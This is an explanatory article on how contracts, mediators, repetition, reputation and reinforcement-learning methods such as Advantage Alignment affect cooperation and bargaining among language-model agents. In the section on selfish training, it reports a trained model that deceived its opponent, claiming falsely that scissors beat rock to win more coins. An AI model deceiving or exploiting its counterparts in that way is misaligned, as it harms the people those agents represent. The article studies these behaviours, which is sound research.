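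An agreement has to bind both players to bring about cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma will not cooperate if each one only promises payments on its own. The contracts in GT-HarmBench bound only the other player, and they also barely helped.

A mediator can get the same result without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If Column delegates, Row gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by staying out. If Column stays out, the mediator defects for Row, as a selfish Row would have done anyway. Row therefore never does worse by delegating.

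### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that in any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers, each of the four mechanisms makes the payoffs of the better outcome achievable in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. This rules out empty threats, because a punishment must be worth carrying out when the time comes.

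Repetition and reputation work only if another round is likely enough. At an 80% chance, a player can expect four more rounds, so defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 point now but loses 4 later if the partner never cooperates again. Reputation also needs the extended version, because a player has to know whether a partner defected to exploit somebody or to punish them.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that players will find the good equilibrium, because everyone rejecting any contract and defecting is still an equilibrium. It also covers only outcomes that everybody prefers, so it doesn't apply to an outcome that raises the total but leaves one player worse off. Some familiar remedies, such as non-binding talk or letting one player commit first, don't qualify as mechanisms because they leave defection the dominant choice.

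### Contracts and mediators worked best

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the average points that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
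|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Reputation, extended | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 22.7% | not calculated |
| Reputation, basic | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32.1% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69.5% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80.1% | 99.9% |

Repetition worked well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game but not in the other two games. It worked much less well in the reputation games, where partners changed every round. In the first round, before anyone had a history, the models other than Gemini free-rode in the public goods game and undercut in the Traveler's Dilemma 50% to 100% of the time. Models then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, so early defection was hard to reverse.

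Some of the models' behaviour under reputation makes little strategic sense. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, although they then had less to gain from a good reputation. The extended version gave them extra information that the theorem requires, but this made the results worse.

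In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier for a model to understand. A contract states the new incentives outright, while a model has to interpret a history. Tewolde also warns against treating the ranking as final, because the study tried only one or two versions of each mechanism. The reputation systems, for instance, gave the models no shared rule for what counts as bad behaviour.

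Letting the models draft the contracts worked because one good draft was usually enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the drafts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, no matter what the other players did. In the trust game, only Claude's drafts were reliable, at 83%, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

A contract can raise the group's total payoff while one party still does badly. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning earned an average of 114% of the cooperative payoff across the four games, while Claude earned 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though this figure varied widely between repetitions. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

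The last column of the table shows what happens when models that earn more become more common. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o dies out, and the little cooperation there was disappears with it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection pushes cooperation close to 100%, because the models that use the mechanism well earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanisms are robust against strong models. But selection here only changes the shares of six existing models, whereas training might produce a new one that has learned to exploit the mechanism.

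### The case for rules, and what they need

Tewolde imagines a platform where agents from different companies trade services and share resources. Its designer can't choose what the agents care about. A prosocial prompt or moral training helps only if users and developers decide to use it, and its effect may not last under pressure to earn more. Rules like those in CoopEval don't require an agent to care about anyone else. This fits the models' stated reasons for cooperating, which were mostly about maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium.

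Somebody still has to enforce the rules, and in CoopEval a program does this at no cost to the players. Outside the laboratory, each mechanism makes its own demands:

- **Repetition** needs players who can recognise each other and don't know which round is the last.
- **Reputation** needs records that a player can't forge, or escape by returning under a new name.
- **Mediation** needs a third party that everyone trusts to follow its published plan and that has the power to act for them.
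- **Contracts** need a way to observe who defected and to collect the payment.

Contracts need larger payments when some defections go undetected. If only half are detected, the payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to be at least 2 instead of 1, because a defector expects to pay only half the time. Payments also need a currency that both sides value. Tewolde and colleagues give the counterexample of an object with sentimental value, which is worth less to the recipient than to the person who gives it up.

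A mechanism can also lead agents to cooperate for poor reasons. In a follow-up study that Tewolde describes, agents received a score for how similar their decisions were to their partner's. They generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary. Anyone able to invent a score could therefore use it to exploit them.

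### Asking or training a model to care

Prompting is the easiest way to change how a model plays. The personas that Abels and colleagues wrote had a large effect, but prompts aren't dependable. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, models sometimes cooperated less when told to be cooperative than when told to be selfish.

Fine-tuning (training a finished model further) could make concern for others less dependent on the prompt. Tewolde and colleagues cite *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), in which Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned models towards moral decisions. The simplest moral reward is the sum of all players' payoffs, which corresponds to a welfare weight of 1. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested a model trained this way against one trained to be selfish.

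They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training makes the more rewarding ones more likely. In one of their games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, each player gets coins in proportion to their claim.

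If both players always claim all the coins, each gets five a round, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If they always give all the coins to whoever values them more, they average 50 each, because the player with the winning hand changes over time. They can do this only if they tell each other the truth about their hands. However, a greedy player gains by claiming coins it hardly values.

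The researchers first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on their own payoffs alone. All of them became greedy in this game and two others. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models started out fairly cooperative but lost that cooperativeness during training.

| Training of a Qwen 2.5 model | Average against a copy of itself | Average against a greedy player | What the greedy player gets |
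|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Two models trained to maximize the players' combined points do almost as well as possible when they play each other. Against a greedy player, such a model earns 10 points less than a greedy player would in its place, while its opponent earns nearly twice what it would against another greedy player. The combined total is still higher than for two greedy players (68 against 55), which is an improvement by that measure alone, though the generous model's owner probably wouldn't consider it one.

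### Learning to cooperate without being exploited

The last row of the table comes from a method called Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues adapted from earlier work on small neural networks. An action's "advantage" is how much more it earned than the player usually earns in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a high advantage for the player itself. Leaving out some discounting, Advantage Alignment reinforces actions according to

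own advantage now + β × (own recent advantages) × partner's advantage now

where β is a positive number that the researchers set. The term β × (own recent advantages) plays the part of a welfare weight that changes during the game. If recent rounds have gone well for the player, the weight is positive and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If they have gone badly, it is negative and training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The player therefore learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. The method doesn't assume any real concern for the partner, since its purpose is to make cooperating pay for a partner that responds to incentives.

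In Trust-and-Split, a model trained with Advantage Alignment scores only 1.3 points less than a greedy player would against a greedy opponent. It scores 11.6 points more than a greedy player would against another model trained the same way. If agents met at random and people copied whichever scored more, Advantage Alignment would therefore spread once it made up about a tenth of the population. A model trained on the sum of both players' rewards would never spread this way among greedy players, because a greedy player scores at least as much as it does, whether the opponent is greedy or trained on the sum.

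The researchers also trained new selfish models to beat a fixed opponent. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the new model learned to take more and more of the coins. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Against an Advantage Alignment model, the selfish model learned to cooperate, because no other strategy scored higher.

The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy models, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, ended in malformed output. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, though using the trained model doesn't. The trained models also exploited unconditional cooperators somewhat, earning 44.9 against their 37.1. Prompting an untrained model to play something like tit-for-tat was much easier and worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it didn't produce robust cooperation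 in the other two games.

### Training a negotiator for its own side

Much of the 2026 work on bargaining agents trains them to pursue the same goal that made the models in these dilemmas greedy. One reason is that leading models often reveal their principal's private information without being asked and give way at the first resistance, as Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. They therefore trained a small model by rewarding it only for its own principal's result. When it bought goods in a simulated marketplace, its score rose from 0.17 to 0.84 out of 1. The score is the buyer's share of the surplus, with failed talks counted as 0, so any gain from a better price came at the seller's expense.

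The effect of this kind of training on joint surplus depends on what there is to negotiate. The most direct evidence comes from *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* by Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), who work at Intercom, a company that sells an AI customer-service agent. They trained Gemma 4 models as sellers of contracts with seven to ten terms. On some terms the buyer's and seller's interests were opposed, and on others both could gain by trading concessions. The reward was the seller's own result, with a penalty for failing to agree. They then tested the trained sellers against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

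The table shows how much each side's result changed with training, in cases where both the trained and untrained models reached a deal. Results run from 0 for a side's worst possible contract to 1 for its best. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model. Model size is in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Seller | Learning rate | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Joint change |
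|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5B | standard | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12B | standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31B | standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 4.5B | tripled | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12B | tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31B | tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3B | ten times | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

At the standard rate, the two larger sellers took nearly all their gains from the buyer, and the joint result didn't change detectably. At the tripled rate, about half of their gain was new value. The 2.3B seller with the most aggressive training gained the most but created no new value. Selfish training didn't reduce the joint result in these deals, but it was a poor way to increase it. A test that scored only the seller would give the 31B model about the same score at both rates, even though the buyer lost almost twice as much at the standard rate.

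Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and their joint score adds up two scales that may not be comparable, so their results are not enough to conclude that a higher learning rate makes negotiators more considerate. They did find that the larger trained sellers tended to open with a detailed offer in their own favour. At the tripled learning rate, the 31B model named terms in its first message 99.7% of the time, up from 26.0% before training.

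When price is the only term, hard bargaining cannot create value and may destroy it by preventing deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, models learned first by imitating recorded negotiations and then through reinforcement learning. Imitation roughly doubled the share of the surplus that they claimed in completed deals. But when a 14B seller faced GPT-4.1, both sides ended up with less, because the seller closed only 49.3% of the deals that could have benefited both, down from 97.3%. Even if it had claimed 68% of the surplus in completed deals, the top of the range for these sellers, it would have kept about a third of the available surplus on average, less than the 38% it kept before training. Reinforcement learning raised the deal rate to 99.0%, but the seller's share fell back to about where it had started.

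Pursuing self-interest can also increase total surplus. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that had one item, three possible buyers and too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. The seller earned more by finding the buyer with the largest budget, and by the end of training about 97% of its deals were with that buyer. In one example, the item cost the seller $18.75, and the buyers' budgets were $38.37, $25.83 and $17.64. If budgets reflect what the item is worth to each buyer, selling to the first creates a surplus of $19.62, while selling to the second creates only $7.08. The seller also learned to keep much more of the surplus, so the total could rise without the buyer gaining anything.

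### Selfish partners, costs and new games

A well-enforced contract protects most dependably against a selfish partner because it penalizes defection whatever the partner's motives are. Where nobody can enforce a contract, training an agent to reciprocate gives some of the same protection, but only if the agent meets the same partner repeatedly. A prompt that simply asks for generosity does not protect against a selfish partner.

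The methods also differ in how much the principal loses by using them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the principal loses nothing under a contract if both players cooperate, though Claude's results show that an agent may sign a bad one. Two Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6 out of a possible 50, so their users missed some of the gains from cooperation. In bargaining over a fixed surplus, even a modest welfare weight costs the principal money unless the other side's agent has one too. A reciprocal agent could avoid much of that loss, but Piche and colleagues tested theirs on splitting items, not on negotiating for a real user.

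Every remedy has difficulty with new games. The theorem behind the mechanisms covers a very wide range of games, but someone has to write a suitable contract for each game, and most of the models did this unreliably in the trust game. Contracts were also the only mechanism that failed to solve the Stag Hunt for GPT-4o and Qwen, perhaps because they complicated a simple game.

Training transfers unevenly to new situations. Hua and colleagues trained a model in each of six settings and tested it in all the others. Skills carried over between games with a similar structure, but training on a game unlike the rest didn't help in the others. When Tabacof and Joglekar tested their trained sellers on used cars, which weren't in the training, only two of eight versions did detectably better than the untrained model. New opponents may be less of a problem than new games. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate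 using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained bargaining agent kept its advantage against stronger opponents it hadn't met before. That agent, too, had learned to maximise its own surplus, so the skill that carried over was claiming value. It is not yet known whether a learned habit of cooperating would carry over as well.
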